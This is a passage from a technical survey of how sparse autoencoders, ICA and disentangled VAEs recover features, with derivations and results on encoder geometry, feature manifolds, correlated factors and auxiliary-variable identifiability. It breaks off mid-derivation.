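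Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger test of the narrow case in *SynthSAEBench*. They generated activations from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The features have correlations and hierarchies, so a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is. Each feature is a straight direction and the true L0 is 34, so the assumptions about linear, sparse features hold by construction. They trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents at L0 values from 15 to 45 and used F1 to score each latent as a detector of its closest feature. F1 is 1 if the latent fires exactly when the feature is active, and both false alarms and misses lower it.

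No autoencoder scored above about 0.88 at any L0. Logistic regression classifiers trained with labels on the same activations averaged 0.974, so the activations contained the information in an easily readable form. Matching Pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time to fit what the earlier ones have not yet reconstructed, had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. As the researchers packed the features more tightly, its reconstruction improved and its recovery of the features got worse.

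Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the autoencoders and their training are the bottleneck, and that researchers can't attribute every failure to activations that aren't linear. Their benchmark supports this, though it gives the autoencoder a quarter as many latents as there are features. They defend that choice by arguing that language models have more features than any autoencoder has latents. If so, even an analyst who finds the right L0 should expect latents that are partly mixtures of features.

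### The geometry built into the encoder

An autoencoder with enough latents and a sensible L0 still makes assumptions about how concepts are arranged in space. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, derive these assumptions from the encoder. A typical encoder first computes a list of scores, v = Wᵀx + b, with one score per latent. It then replaces v with the nearest point in some set S of permitted codes:

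encoder(x) = the z in S that minimises ‖z − v‖².

For a ReLU encoder, S contains every code without negative entries. For TopK, a code must also have at most k nonzero entries. JumpReLU combines the ReLU projection with a second projection that switches each latent on or off. If the scores are (3, −1, 2, 0.5), ReLU returns (3, 0, 2, 0.5), TopK with k = 1 returns (3, 0, 0, 0), and JumpReLU with all thresholds at 1 returns (3, 0, 2, 0).

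The set S and the scores together determine where in activation space a latent can fire, a region Hindupur and colleagues call its receptive field. A latent can stand for one concept only if its receptive field contains the activations for that concept and excludes the others, so the shape of the field is an assumption about the shape of the concept.

| Encoder | Where a latent fires | What concepts have to be like | Concepts that a flat boundary can't isolate | Concepts of different dimension |
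|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | Separable by a flat boundary | No | Yes |
| JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | Separable by a flat boundary | No | Yes |
| TopK | In a union of pyramid-shaped regions | Separable by angle, and all of the same dimension | Partly | No |

Suppose a network represents "warm", "hot" and "scalding" at increasing distances along one direction. A ReLU latent can fire for "scalding" alone or for "hot" and "scalding" together, but it can't fire for "hot" alone, because no flat boundary separates "hot" from both of its neighbours. TopK has trouble too, because without biases, doubling the activation doubles every score and keeps their ranking the same, so the same latents fire at every distance.

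Hindupur and colleagues tested the flat-boundary assumption on clusters of points in two dimensions, with each cluster standing for a concept. A flat boundary could separate a cluster from the others if it was far from the centre, but not if it was near the centre. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on separable clusters but never exceeded 0.5 on inseparable ones. A latent that fires on the right cluster and two others of the same size would score 0.5. TopK did somewhat poorly on both kinds of cluster.

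A second experiment used five clusters in 128 dimensions. Points in the simplest cluster varied in 6 directions and points in the most complex one in 126. TopK activated the same number of latents, k, for all five. It explained 80% of a cluster's variance only if k was larger than the cluster's dimension, so a k that suited the simplest cluster was far too small for the others. With ReLU and JumpReLU, the number of active latents varied to suit the cluster.

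To show that a different assumption gives different results, the researchers designed an encoder called SpaDE. Each latent has a prototype, which is a point in activation space, and its score depends on the squared distance from the activation to that point:

z = sparsemax(−λ‖x − wᵢ‖² for each latent i).

Sparsemax projects the scores onto the set of codes whose entries are nonnegative and sum to 1. Latents with distant prototypes get exactly zero, and any number of the others can be active. SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both the separable and the inseparable cluster. In a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, its best latents also scored 1 for the parts of speech, while those of ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. On activations from the vision model DINOv2, SpaDE had the best latents for all ten image classes tested, and its latents for some classes, such as French horns and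 gas pumps, were perfect.

Because every encoder received the same activations, these experiments establish that the prior affects which concepts an autoencoder can isolate. They are weaker evidence about which encoder suits a language model. The concepts in every test were mutually exclusive, and the toy data formed compact clusters, as a distance-based encoder assumes, whereas activations in a language model are usually thought to be sums of many features at once. SpaDE's codes have to sum to 1, so concepts that occur together must share a fixed total. Its designers don't recommend it for every purpose, and they warn that it will also have trouble with concepts that distance doesn't separate.

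The L1 penalty also biases the autoencoder towards concepts that occupy few dimensions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses a case in which a complex behaviour spread over many directions tends to occur with a simple cue on a single direction, such as the word "therefore" in a passage of reasoning. To isolate the effect of the penalty, the analysis assumes that the dictionary is already correct. When the directions are perpendicular, minimising the L1 objective shrinks every coefficient by a fixed threshold and sets anything below the threshold to zero.

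Let the threshold be 0.3 and the cue have strength 1. The cue's coefficient shrinks to 0.7, which preserves 49% of its energy (the squared length). Now give the behaviour the same total energy, but spread it over 100 directions as Gaussian coefficients with a standard deviation of 0.1. A coefficient then has to be more than three standard deviations from zero to survive. The theorem bounds the surviving fraction of the energy by

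√(2/π) · exp(−u²/2)/u,

where u is the threshold divided by the standard deviation. For u = 3 the bound is 0.3%, and the exact figure is 0.04%. An analyst would see a latent for the cue and almost nothing of the behaviour, even though the two had equal energy in the activation. The paper presents the theorem as a motivation for experiments, since trained autoencoders learn their dictionaries and don't solve the L1 problem exactly.

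### Codes that depend on earlier tokens

The loss of a sparse autoencoder also treats successive tokens as independent, although the preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of an activation's variance. Lubana and colleagues obtained that figure by measuring how much of the activation lies in the span of the activations before it. Some overlap is inevitable. In a model as wide as Gemma-2-2b (2,304 dimensions), 500 random directions would account for about 22% of an unrelated vector. The researchers also found much more structure in the real activations than in artificial data whose statistics don't change over time.

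They also found that activations become more complex as a text goes on. The intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many numbers are needed to describe the variation among activations, rose steadily with position in the text but stayed nearly constant in the artificial data. An autoencoder that activates the same number of latents at every position may therefore activate too many early in a passage and too few later. BatchTopK and JumpReLU can activate more latents on some tokens than on others, but their training objectives still treat every token separately.

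A false independence assumption can be harmless. An autoencoder receives each activation in full, including whatever the network has carried over from earlier tokens, and it can give neighbouring tokens similar codes. Lubana and colleagues therefore derive a specific harm, which they call support switching. A code's support is its set of active latents. Suppose that the data around some activation can vary in m independent directions. With a fixed support of K latents, the autoencoder can reconstruct only points in a K-dimensional flat region. If K is smaller than m, it can't reproduce all the variation, so a low error requires different supports for some activations that lie arbitrarily close together. The same happens when K equals m if the data curve out of the flat region.

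The budget can then make two nearly identical activations appear to involve different concepts. How often this happens depends on how m compares with L0 in a real model. The rise in intrinsic dimension makes it more likely late in a text, but doesn't prove that m exceeds the 100 or more active latents that some autoencoders allow.

To relax the assumption, Lubana and colleagues developed Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into a predictable and a novel part:

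xₜ ≈ D(z_pred + z_novel).

An attention layer computes z_pred from the earlier tokens, with the current activation as its query. A standard sparse encoder then computes z_novel from what remains. The method still requires sparsity and assumes independence over time, but only for z_novel.

On web text, Temporal Feature Analysis and a BatchTopK autoencoder had the same normalised error, 0.139, so reconstruction error gives no reason to prefer either, but their codes were quite different. The researchers separated the activations into slowly and quickly changing components and measured how closely each code matched them, with 1 being a perfect match. Standard autoencoders scored 0.35 to 0.37 for the slow component and 0.54 for the fast one. Temporal Feature Analysis produces two codes. Its predictable code scored 0.75 for the slow component, and its novel code scored 0.75 for the fast one. In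 50 synthetic stories with clear scene changes, the predictable codes were more similar within an event than across events, whereas standard codes mostly grouped tokens by word.

The predictable code is smooth partly by construction, because it is essentially a weighted average over earlier tokens, and neighbouring tokens share nearly all of these. Its smoothness therefore reflects its prior as well as the network. An intervention gives better evidence that the code captures something the network uses. The researchers fed Gemma-2-2b a long random walk on a graph whose nodes were ordinary words, until the model's predictions followed the graph. They then used each code to edit the model's activations, to try to make it continue as if from a different node. This worked as expected for four of the nine nodes with the predictable code and for none with the other codes.

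In defense of standard autoencoders, one can argue that the word-level latents people have found with them are real, since the novel codes yielded latents that were just as easy to interpret. The assumption may also be nearly right in some layers. About 80% of the way through a Llama model, the predictable part of the activations no longer dominated, and Lubana and colleagues suggest that standard autoencoders might have suitable priors for such deep layers. In the middle layers, a standard autoencoder's prior makes it show what changes from one token to the next more clearly than what persists.

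### Curved features

A sparse autoencoder also assumes that each feature is a single direction that varies only in strength. Some concepts seem to have a different shape. The days of the week lie roughly on a circle in the activations of several language models, with Sunday next to Monday. Researchers call such a curve or surface a feature manifold.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained L1-penalized ReLU autoencoders on points from a circle of radius 1. Four latents can reconstruct the circle, two for each axis because latents can't be negative, but autoencoders with 8 or 24 latents achieved a slightly lower loss by tiling the circle, with each latent covering a short arc.

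The L1 penalty encourages tiling. To reconstruct a point between two latent directions, the autoencoder has to activate both latents, and the sum of their activations is larger when the directions are farther apart. If n directions are evenly spaced and the reconstruction is exact, the average penalty is tan(π/n)/(π/n), which is 1.27 for 4 latents, 1.05 for 8 and 1.01 for 24. The number of latents on the circle therefore reflects the penalty and the size of the dictionary. The circle itself comes from the data, but it isn't made up of 24 separate concepts.

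Michaud and colleagues worried that tiling might use up latents that rarer features need. Their model treats training as a problem of allocation. Feature i occurs with frequency pᵢ, and giving it nᵢ latents leaves a loss L(nᵢ), so the autoencoder minimises Σ pᵢL(nᵢ) for a fixed total number of latents N. They assume that frequencies fall as a power law, pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α), and that extra latents reduce the loss on a manifold as n^−β. At the optimum, one more latent brings the same benefit wherever it goes, which gives

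nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β)).

If β is larger than α, the number of features that receive at least one latent grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), because common manifolds keep absorbing latents. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents would find only about five times as many features. In one simulation where the most common feature was the single manifold, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

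The best argument against this scenario comes from the same study. A real feature probably varies in strength as well as position along the curve. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the autoencoders stopped tiling. The loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension of the space containing the manifold, or, for a circle, the four latents along the axes.

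Tiling would lower the L1 penalty by the same proportion at every distance, so the prior still favours it, but the one-layer encoder probably prevents it. Each latent fires beyond a flat boundary, and a boundary that picks out a short arc of one circle picks out a much longer arc of a larger circle and may miss a smaller one.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of tiling in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. Large-scale tiling should produce many latents with almost the same decoder direction. They found few, and in the autoencoder they examined closely, each latent in these near-identical pairs had a partner that never fired. They leave open whether manifolds waste latents in practice, because nobody knows α or β for a real network.

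Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied this question in the language model Llama3.1-8B. Activations for ages, years, temperatures, colours and days formed smooth curves and surfaces. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the typical position for "Wednesday" to that for "Thursday", the model's predictions also changed gradually. The model therefore seems to use the positions in between.

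They distinguish three ways in which an autoencoder can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the space containing the manifold and represents every point on it. In shattering, separate latents cover separate pieces, as in the tiled circle. In dilution, many latents overlap and no small group is enough. Their theorem guarantees capture if the right group exists in the dictionary, the reconstruction error is low and the dictionary's directions are distinct enough. For a manifold in a plane, the cosine between any two latents must be below 1/3. The 24 latents that tile a circle fail this condition because neighbours have a cosine of 0.97. The theorem also assumes an ideal sparse code, which a trained one-layer encoder may not find.

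In synthetic data with 48 known manifolds, autoencoders shattered the manifolds when too few latents were active, captured them at an intermediate number, and diluted them when too many were active. Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of autoencoder on Llama, with L0 values of 64, 128 and 256, and measured how well the best small group of latents could reconstruct each manifold. Reconstruction kept improving as the group grew well past the dimension of the space containing the manifold, which is a sign of dilution. When representing calendar years, most autoencoders learned some latents that fired every ten years, following the last digit, and others that carried information about the decade.

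This result is less reassuring than the toy experiments of Michaud and colleagues, where features of varying strength led to a compact group. Those experiments used one manifold at a time, whereas a language model superimposes many, and its autoencoders have to reconstruct them all with one dictionary.

Bhalla and colleagues also offer the best defence of the autoencoders. If the reconstruction is good, the codes as a whole must preserve the geometry of the activations, whatever the individual latents look like. An analyst might then recover the manifold by finding which latents belong together. On this view, the mistake is to interpret each latent separately. This view would also help explain why two training runs can learn different latents for the same manifold, since there are many ways to divide a manifold among latents.

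To find the groups, the researchers recorded which latents were active on each input and fitted an Ising model to these records. The model estimates how strongly each pair of latents tends to fire together or exclude one another, after accounting for how often each fires and for the influence of the other latents. Links are positive between latents that jointly capture a manifold and negative between latents that shatter one. In Llama, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as an unexpected group that tracks the degree of measurement error in scientific text. Grouping latents by the similarity of their decoder directions failed to separate colours, days and temperatures.

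The recovery is unreliable, as its inventors acknowledge. Many latents in a diluted code respond to parts of several concepts, which blurs the pattern of which latents fire together. An analyst also has to assume that strongly linked latents share a manifold, but latents can also be linked because their concepts tend to appear in the same texts. The Ising model only partly corrects for this by accounting for other latents when it estimates each link.

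## What happens when the true factors are not independent?

Concepts that often appear in the same texts, such as legal content and a formal tone, have correlated latents. ICA and many of its nonlinear descendants look for latents that are independent, and therefore uncorrelated, so they cannot match correlated latents exactly. The size of the error depends on the correlation and on which uncorrelated coordinates the method returns.

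### The best score that uncorrelated outputs can reach

Take two latents z₁ and z₂ with mean 0, variance 1 and a positive correlation r. Their sum has variance 2(1 + r), their difference has variance 2(1 − r), and the sum and difference are uncorrelated. Scaling both to variance 1 gives

p = (z₁ + z₂)/√(2(1 + r))
m = (z₁ − z₂)/√(2(1 − r)).

Write a = √((1 + r)/2) and b = √((1 − r)/2). Then p has correlation a with both latents, while m has correlation b with z₁ and −b with z₂. If a linear method returns uncorrelated outputs of variance 1, they must be a rotation of p and m, up to order and sign:

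y₁ = p cos φ + m sin φ
y₂ = p sin φ − m cos φ.

The correlation of y₁ with z₁ is a cos φ + b sin φ, and that of y₂ with z₂ is a sin φ + b cos φ. Their average is (a + b)(cos φ + sin φ)/2, which is largest at φ = 45°:

best MCC = (a + b)/√2 = (√(1 + r) + √(1 − r))/2.

| Correlation r | Best MCC (φ = 45°) | Worst MCC (φ = 0°) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.707 |
| 0.3 | 0.988 | 0.699 |
| 0.6 | 0.949 | 0.671 |
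| 0.9 | 0.847 | 0.599 |

For small r, the best MCC is about 1 − r²/8, so a correlation of 0.1 lowers it by only about 0.001. Nonlinear methods with uncorrelated outputs cannot score higher, because any part of an output that is uncorrelated with both latents only reduces the score.

The highest possible MCC drops when many latents are correlated. *Optimal whitening and decorrelation* (2015) shows that if P is the correlation matrix of the latents and each latent is paired with one of a set of uncorrelated outputs, the correlations within the pairs sum to at most the trace of P^(1/2), which is the sum of the square roots of P's eigenvalues. For 100 latents with pairwise correlations of 0.3, this sum is about 88.4, so the best MCC is 0.884.

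Even outputs that reach the ceiling mix the true factors. With r = 0.6, the best output for z₁ is 1.19z₁ − 0.40z₂. If z₁ measures legal content and z₂ measures formality, a text with average legal content (z₁ = 0) and a formality of 1 (z₂ = 1) gets a legal score of −0.40.

Actual recovery can be worse because methods choose φ by some other criterion. Suppose z₂ = 0.6z₁ + 0.8e, where e is independent of z₁ and both are non-Gaussian. ICA then recovers z₁ and e, the independent components of the data. It gets z₁ exactly right, but e has a correlation of 0.8 with z₂, so the MCC is 0.90 instead of 0.949. A method that returns p and m, the "size" and "contrast" of the two latents, has an MCC of 0.671.

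This limit does not apply to sparse autoencoders, because their latents can be correlated. This is why the toy autoencoders with the right L0 could recover correlated features exactly.

### How much independence a linear method needs

Uncorrelated latents can still be dependent. Suppose s₁ = σε₁ and s₂ = σε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ are independent with mean 0, and σ is a positive scale that varies from sample to sample independently of both. When s₁ is large, σ is probably large too, so s₂ is probably far from zero, but the expected value of s₂ is still zero.

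Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025), in *Beyond independent component analysis*, show that dependence of this kind need not prevent recovery. They call latents pairwise mean independent if knowing one never changes the expected value of another:

E(sᵢ | sⱼ) = E(sᵢ) for all i ≠ j.

Latents with a shared scale, sᵢ = σεᵢ, are mean independent, since E(s₁ | s₂) = E(σ | s₂) E(ε₁) = 0. The main theorem covers x = As with an invertible A. If the latents are pairwise mean independent and "sufficiently general", the data determine A up to the order and scale of its columns.

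The proof uses cumulants, which are combinations of the averages of products of the latents. With two uncorrelated latents of mean 0 and variance 1, there are five fourth-order cumulants: the excess kurtoses K₁ and K₂, the term C = E(s₁²s₂²) − 1, and the two terms E(s₁³s₂) and E(s₁s₂³). C is positive when the latents tend to be large together. Independence makes the last three zero, whereas pairwise mean independence does so only for E(s₁³s₂) and E(s₁s₂³). If we rotate the axes by θ, these two become

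E(y₁³y₂) = sin θ cos θ [K₂ sin²θ − K₁ cos²θ + 3C(cos²θ − sin²θ)]
E(y₁y₂³) = sin θ cos θ [K₂ cos²θ − K₁ sin²θ − 3C(cos²θ − sin²θ)].

The two terms sum to sin θ cos θ (K₂ − K₁). If K₁ and K₂ differ, both terms can vanish only when θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, and such a rotation only reorders the latents or flips their signs. If K₁ and K₂ are equal, both terms also vanish at 45 degrees, so the method cannot distinguish the two sets of axes.

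This calculation explains one of the conditions behind "sufficiently general". Fourth-order cumulants identify the axes only if every latent has a different excess kurtosis. Third-order cumulants, which measure skewness, identify them if at most one latent has zero skewness. Comon's theorem for independent latents requires only that at most one be Gaussian, but non-Gaussianity isn't enough here. If ε₁ and ε₂ are Gaussian with the same variance, the shared scale gives both latents heavy tails, but their joint distribution is still rotationally symmetric and so has no preferred axes. Two uniform latents also can't be identified, because rotating them by 45 degrees makes them dependent but leaves them pairwise mean independent.

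Ribot and colleagues prove that weakening the assumption further, by dropping the condition for even a single ordered pair, generically makes A unidentifiable from the cumulants of any one order. The example of two latents suggests why, since a single equation for the one unknown angle can have a wrong solution. With K₁ = 3, K₂ = 6 and C = 0.5, the term E(y₁³y₂) is zero on the true axes and again at 30 degrees, where only the nonzero value of E(y₁y₂³) shows that the axes are wrong. Because the result is generic, it allows exceptions. For example, if s₁ is Gaussian and s₂ is a rescaled copy of s₁² − 1, then s₁ completely determines s₂, but the fourth-order cumulants still identify the axes.

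Pairwise mean independence helps with latents that become large together, but it still requires zero correlation, so it doesn't help with concepts that occur together. If each feature is either on or off, the condition is equivalent to ordinary independence, because the expected value of one feature given another is the probability that it is on given the other.

Suppose the latents are only pairwise mean independent, but the analyst assumes full independence. A common ICA rule chooses the axes that maximise the sum of the squared excess kurtoses of the outputs. For two latents, this sum is K₁² + K₂² on the true axes and (K₁ + K₂ + 6C)²/8 at 45 degrees to them, and the maximum is always one of these two values. If the excess kurtoses are 3 and 6, the sum is 45 on the true axes, while at 45 degrees it is 18 when C = 0.5 and 55 when C = 2. The rule therefore finds the true axes until C reaches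 about 1.66, where its solution jumps by 45 degrees. Smaller violations don't shift the solution because the slope of the objective is zero on the true axes for every C.

Ribot and colleagues found a threshold in simulations too. They drew a million samples from a family of two-latent distributions in which a parameter α controls the dependence. The latents are independent at α = 0 and pairwise mean independent at every α. Three ICA algorithms recovered the true axes when α was small but not when it was 0.6 or higher. An algorithm that enforces only pairwise mean independence recovered them in all cases.

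They also tested the methods on electroencephalogram (EEG) recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They reduced the signals from 64 scalp electrodes to five components and measured how much of the fourth-order cumulant tensor remained in the entries that each assumption sets to zero, on a scale from 0 to 1. The lowest residual was 0.54 for full independence and 0.09 for pairwise mean independence. The weaker assumption has an advantage here because it requires only 20 of the 70 distinct entries to be zero, compared with 65 for full independence. Still, a residual of 0.54 is hard to reconcile with independent latents.

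The new algorithm is far too slow for language-model activations. The number of random starts it needed to find the true axes grew roughly as 10^(n−2) for n latents, so ten latents would need about 100 million starts.

### The dispute over ICA for brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen across the brain, and neuroscientists have long used ICA to decompose the scans. *A review of decomposition methods for brain states estimation* distinguishes spatial ICA, which assumes that the maps of different brain states are independent, from temporal ICA, which assumes that their time courses are independent. Both assumptions are doubtful because brain regions work together.

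In *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009) argued that the two most popular ICA algorithms, Infomax and FastICA, succeed because they handle sparse components well. Part of their evidence came from artificial maps, each with a box-shaped active region on a noisy background. The algorithms did well when the boxes were small, even if the components were somewhat dependent, and failed when the boxes were medium or large.

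Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, traced the failures to the shape of the latents' distributions. A component's values come from both the box and the background. With medium and large boxes, the distribution of these values has two peaks and an excess kurtosis near zero, but both algorithms are usually configured for distributions with one peak and heavy tails. Calhoun and colleagues repeated the experiment with independent components and added a fourth, larger box size. They also tested Infomax with a light-tailed assumed density and ICA-EBM, which adapts to many distributions. They counted an error below 0.1 as good, with 0 meaning perfect separation.

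| Active region | Excess kurtosis | Infomax, heavy tails | FastICA | Infomax, light tails | ICA-EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.81 to 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.09 to 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00 to 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The standard algorithms did best with the very large box, which is strong evidence against the claim that they need small active regions. However, the disagreement is partly about the word "sparse". The very large box is the least sparse case if sparsity means a small active region, but when the box covers almost everything, the background is the rare part. After ICA subtracts the mean, most values lie near zero and a few are far from it, so the component would also count as sparse under an L1 penalty.

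The title of the reply is too strong for Infomax. The components in the repeated experiment were independent in every case, yet the usual version of Infomax had an error of 0.92 on the large boxes. Infomax finds independent components only when its assumed density is roughly right, as with the L1 rule for Laplace and uniform latents. The title fits ICA-EBM better. Calhoun and colleagues deliberately removed the dependence between components, so their experiment also doesn't show how well any of the four algorithms would separate dependent ones. Nobody knows the true components in real scans, so success there can't show whether they are independent.

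### Nonlinear models with correlated factors

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a neural network that encodes data into latents and decodes them, usually with a fixed prior under which the latents are independent. The latents are disentangled if each depends on a single true factor, and entangled otherwise. Locatello and colleagues showed that when the true factors are independent, entangled and disentangled models can fit equally well. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021) proved that when the factors are dependent, the disentangled model fits worse.

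In their proof, the model's loss in average log-likelihood is the KL divergence from the true distribution of the factors to the one the model implies. A disentangled model transforms each factor separately, so with independent latents it can imply only independent factors. If the true factors are dependent, its smallest possible loss is their mutual information, which is positive, whereas an entangled model can reduce the loss to zero. For two Gaussian factors with correlation r, the mutual information is −½ log(1 − r²), or 0.22 nats per sample at r = 0.6. After 100 samples, the data are typically about five billion times more likely under such an entangled model than under the best disentangled one.

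VAE training doesn't maximise the likelihood exactly, and the methods add penalties meant to encourage disentanglement. To see whether these compensate, Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models on artificially correlated versions of three image data sets. They used the six methods from Locatello's study, and for one pair of factors at a time they drew values with probability proportional to

exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)²/(2σ²)),

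where α matches the ranges of the two factors. Smaller values of σ give stronger correlations. For continuous factors, σ = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 would correspond to correlations of roughly 0.8, 0.4 and 0.15. They then scored how hard it was to separate the two factors in the learned latents, with higher scores meaning more entanglement.

| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | Uncorrelated |
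|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object size and viewing angle (Shapes3D) | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Orientation and horizontal position (dSprites) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Two movements of a robot arm (MPI3D) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The effect was large on Shapes3D, where other pairs of factors had a median score of about 0.09, and much smaller on the other two data sets. When correlations on Shapes3D were strong, one latent typically followed the line along which size and angle rose together, and another followed departures from that line. These two latents are the nonlinear counterparts of p and m, the choice with the lowest MCC.

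Standard disentanglement scores showed no clear trend as the correlation grew. Träuble and colleagues attribute this partly to averaging over all the factors, and the MCC has the same weakness. If only one pair among six factors is correlated, at 0.6, the MCC's ceiling is still 0.983.

The entangled latents still contained the information about the true factors. A model trained on strongly correlated data could reconstruct images with combinations of size and angle it had never seen, and its latents for these images extended the pattern formed by the training data. This made the entanglement fairly easy to correct with labels. Linear regression on 100 labelled images reduced the Shapes3D score from 0.38 to 0.17 at σ = 0.2, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4. The linear correction failed in some other cases, for instance when a factor such as colour had no natural order.

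Training on pairs of images that differed in only one factor worked even better and often gave perfect disentanglement, even though the factors were still correlated across the pairs. To do the same for language-model activations, an analyst would need pairs of texts that differ in only one of the features the model uses, which is hard to guarantee without already knowing those features.

Labels alone don't help if the method still requires independent outputs. In *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) worked out a regression with two noisy factors correlated at 0.8. Ordinary regression explained 91.9% of the factors' variance, but requiring independent predictions reduced this to 69.8%. Most of the drop occurs because uncorrelated outputs cannot fully match correlated factors. At r = 0.8, the best possible correlation between each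 output and its factor is 0.894, so even without noise the outputs can explain only 80% of the factors' variance.

Funke and colleagues instead required the outputs to be independent once the value of a factor is known, which removes only the dependence that the factors don't explain. Their method explained 90.9% of the variance and did equally well when tested on uncorrelated factors, where ordinary regression fell to 87.6%. However, it requires labels for the factors.

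*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) proposes a weaker assumption that requires no labels: every combination of the factors' possible values can occur, even if some combinations are rare. Height and foot length could be strongly correlated, as long as some tall people had small feet. Adding this criterion to existing methods improved disentanglement on common benchmarks by more than 60% in relative terms when the correlations changed.

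Requiring every combination of factor values to be possible can identify the axes if the factors are bounded. Two bounded factors fill a rectangle, and after a 45-degree rotation, some combinations of the new coordinates are impossible. Correlated Gaussian factors cover the whole plane under any rotation, so the criterion can't distinguish the true axes from rotated ones. Hierarchical features violate the criterion, since "golden retriever" can't be active without "dog".

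*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (Jung, Lee and Hong, 2025) builds on the same assumption. The method swaps latents between two images and trains the encoder so that the combined latents decode into a realistic image. On Shapes3D it scored 0.837 on a standard measure of disentanglement, compared with 0.723 for the next best method. The factors in Shapes3D are independent unless someone resamples the dataset, so this comparison doesn't show how well the method works when factors are correlated.

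### Recovering some latents when others are dependent

Dependence among a few latents need not spoil the rest. Zheng and Zhang (2023), in *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity*, split the latents into an independent group s_I and a group s_D whose members may depend on one another in any way. They assume that an observed auxiliary variable u changes the distribution of s_D but not that of s_I:

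p(s | u) = p(s_D | u) Π p(sᵢ), with the product over the latents in s_I.

If u changes s_D in sufficiently varied ways, the two groups can be separated even when the mixing is nonlinear. The recovered s_D contains all the information in the true s_D and nothing from s_I, but its coordinates may be any invertible function of the true ones. If three of ten latents are dependent, four suitable values of u are enough. Zheng and Zhang note that most earlier theorems required u to affect all the latents and to take 2n + 1 values, which would be 21 here.

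Separating the individual members of s_I requires a further assumption called structural sparsity. For each latent in s_I, there must be a set of observed variables that have only that member of s_I in common. For example, if one microphone picks up speakers A and B and another picks up A and C, the pair meets this condition for A, the only speaker they share. Under this condition and some technical ones, the theorem guarantees that the latents in s_I can be recovered individually, up to reordering and a separate transformation of each.

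If s_D splits into groups that are independent of one another given u, each group can be recovered separately. If all the latents in s_D are independent given u, each can be recovered individually. Both results require 2n_D + 1 values of u, where n_D is the number of latents in s_D, so three dependent latents would require seven values.

In experiments on synthetic data with twice as many observed variables as latents, models that met the assumptions had a higher MCC than a baseline without structural sparsity. The mixed experiments used latents that were independent given u, so they didn't test the theory's strongest claim, which allows members of s_D to depend on one another arbitrarily.

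Structural sparsity is plausible for microphones in a large room, but less so for a language model. If each feature's direction has a nonzero entry for every neuron, then every neuron depends on every latent, and no set of neurons isolates a single latent. Even then, s_I and s_D are still guaranteed to be separable as blocks, provided that u leaves the distribution of s_I unchanged and varies that of s_D enough.

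## What happens when the auxiliary variable does not do what the theory requires?

Zheng and Zhang's theorem is one of many that use an auxiliary variable u to handle nonlinear mixing. Khemakhem and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind, the identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE), along with their guarantee. It is a VAE whose prior on the latents depends on u. If u is the language of a text, each language has its own distribution of latents, and all languages share one decoder.

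### What the iVAE requires of u

The iVAE assumes that the data arose from

x = f(z) + ε,

where ε is noise and the latents are independent given u. Since u does not appear in f, the same latents have to produce the same activation, apart from noise, whatever the value of u. Different latents must also produce different values of f.

The distributions of the latents also have to change enough with u. Suppose k parameters describe how each latent's distribution changes (k = 2 for a Gaussian whose mean and variance both change), and collect the parameters of all n latents in a vector λ(u). The theorem requires nk + 1 values of u for which the differences λ(u₁) − λ(u₀), λ(u₂) − λ(u₀) and so on are linearly independent. Ten such Gaussian latents therefore need 21 values. Even a large number of values can fail this condition. If Gaussian latents have mean zero and u multiplies all their variances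 by a common factor, every difference lies along the same line, so fifty languages give only one independent difference, the same as two languages.

It also matters how u changes the latents. If u moves only the means of Gaussian latents with variance 1, the samples for each value of u form a round cloud. Rotating the latents keeps these clouds round, so the rotated latents are still independent given u. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that this ambiguity remains however many values u takes. Unequal changes in variance remove it, as they did for the Gaussian pair with variances 4 and 1, because they stretch the round clouds into ellipses whose axes show the latents' directions.

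### Two conditions and a small correlation

Suppose two latents have mean zero and the mixing function is linear. Two values of u can then be enough, although the theorem would require three if the mixing were nonlinear. In condition 1, the latents are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. In condition 2, the first latent has variance v, the second has variance 1, and their covariance is c. The analyst assumes that c = 0.

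Whitening the data from condition 1 reduces the unknown matrix to a rotation. If the recovered axes make an angle θ with the true ones, the recovered latents are uncorrelated in condition 1 for every θ, and in condition 2 they have covariance

c cos 2θ − ½(v − 1) sin 2θ.

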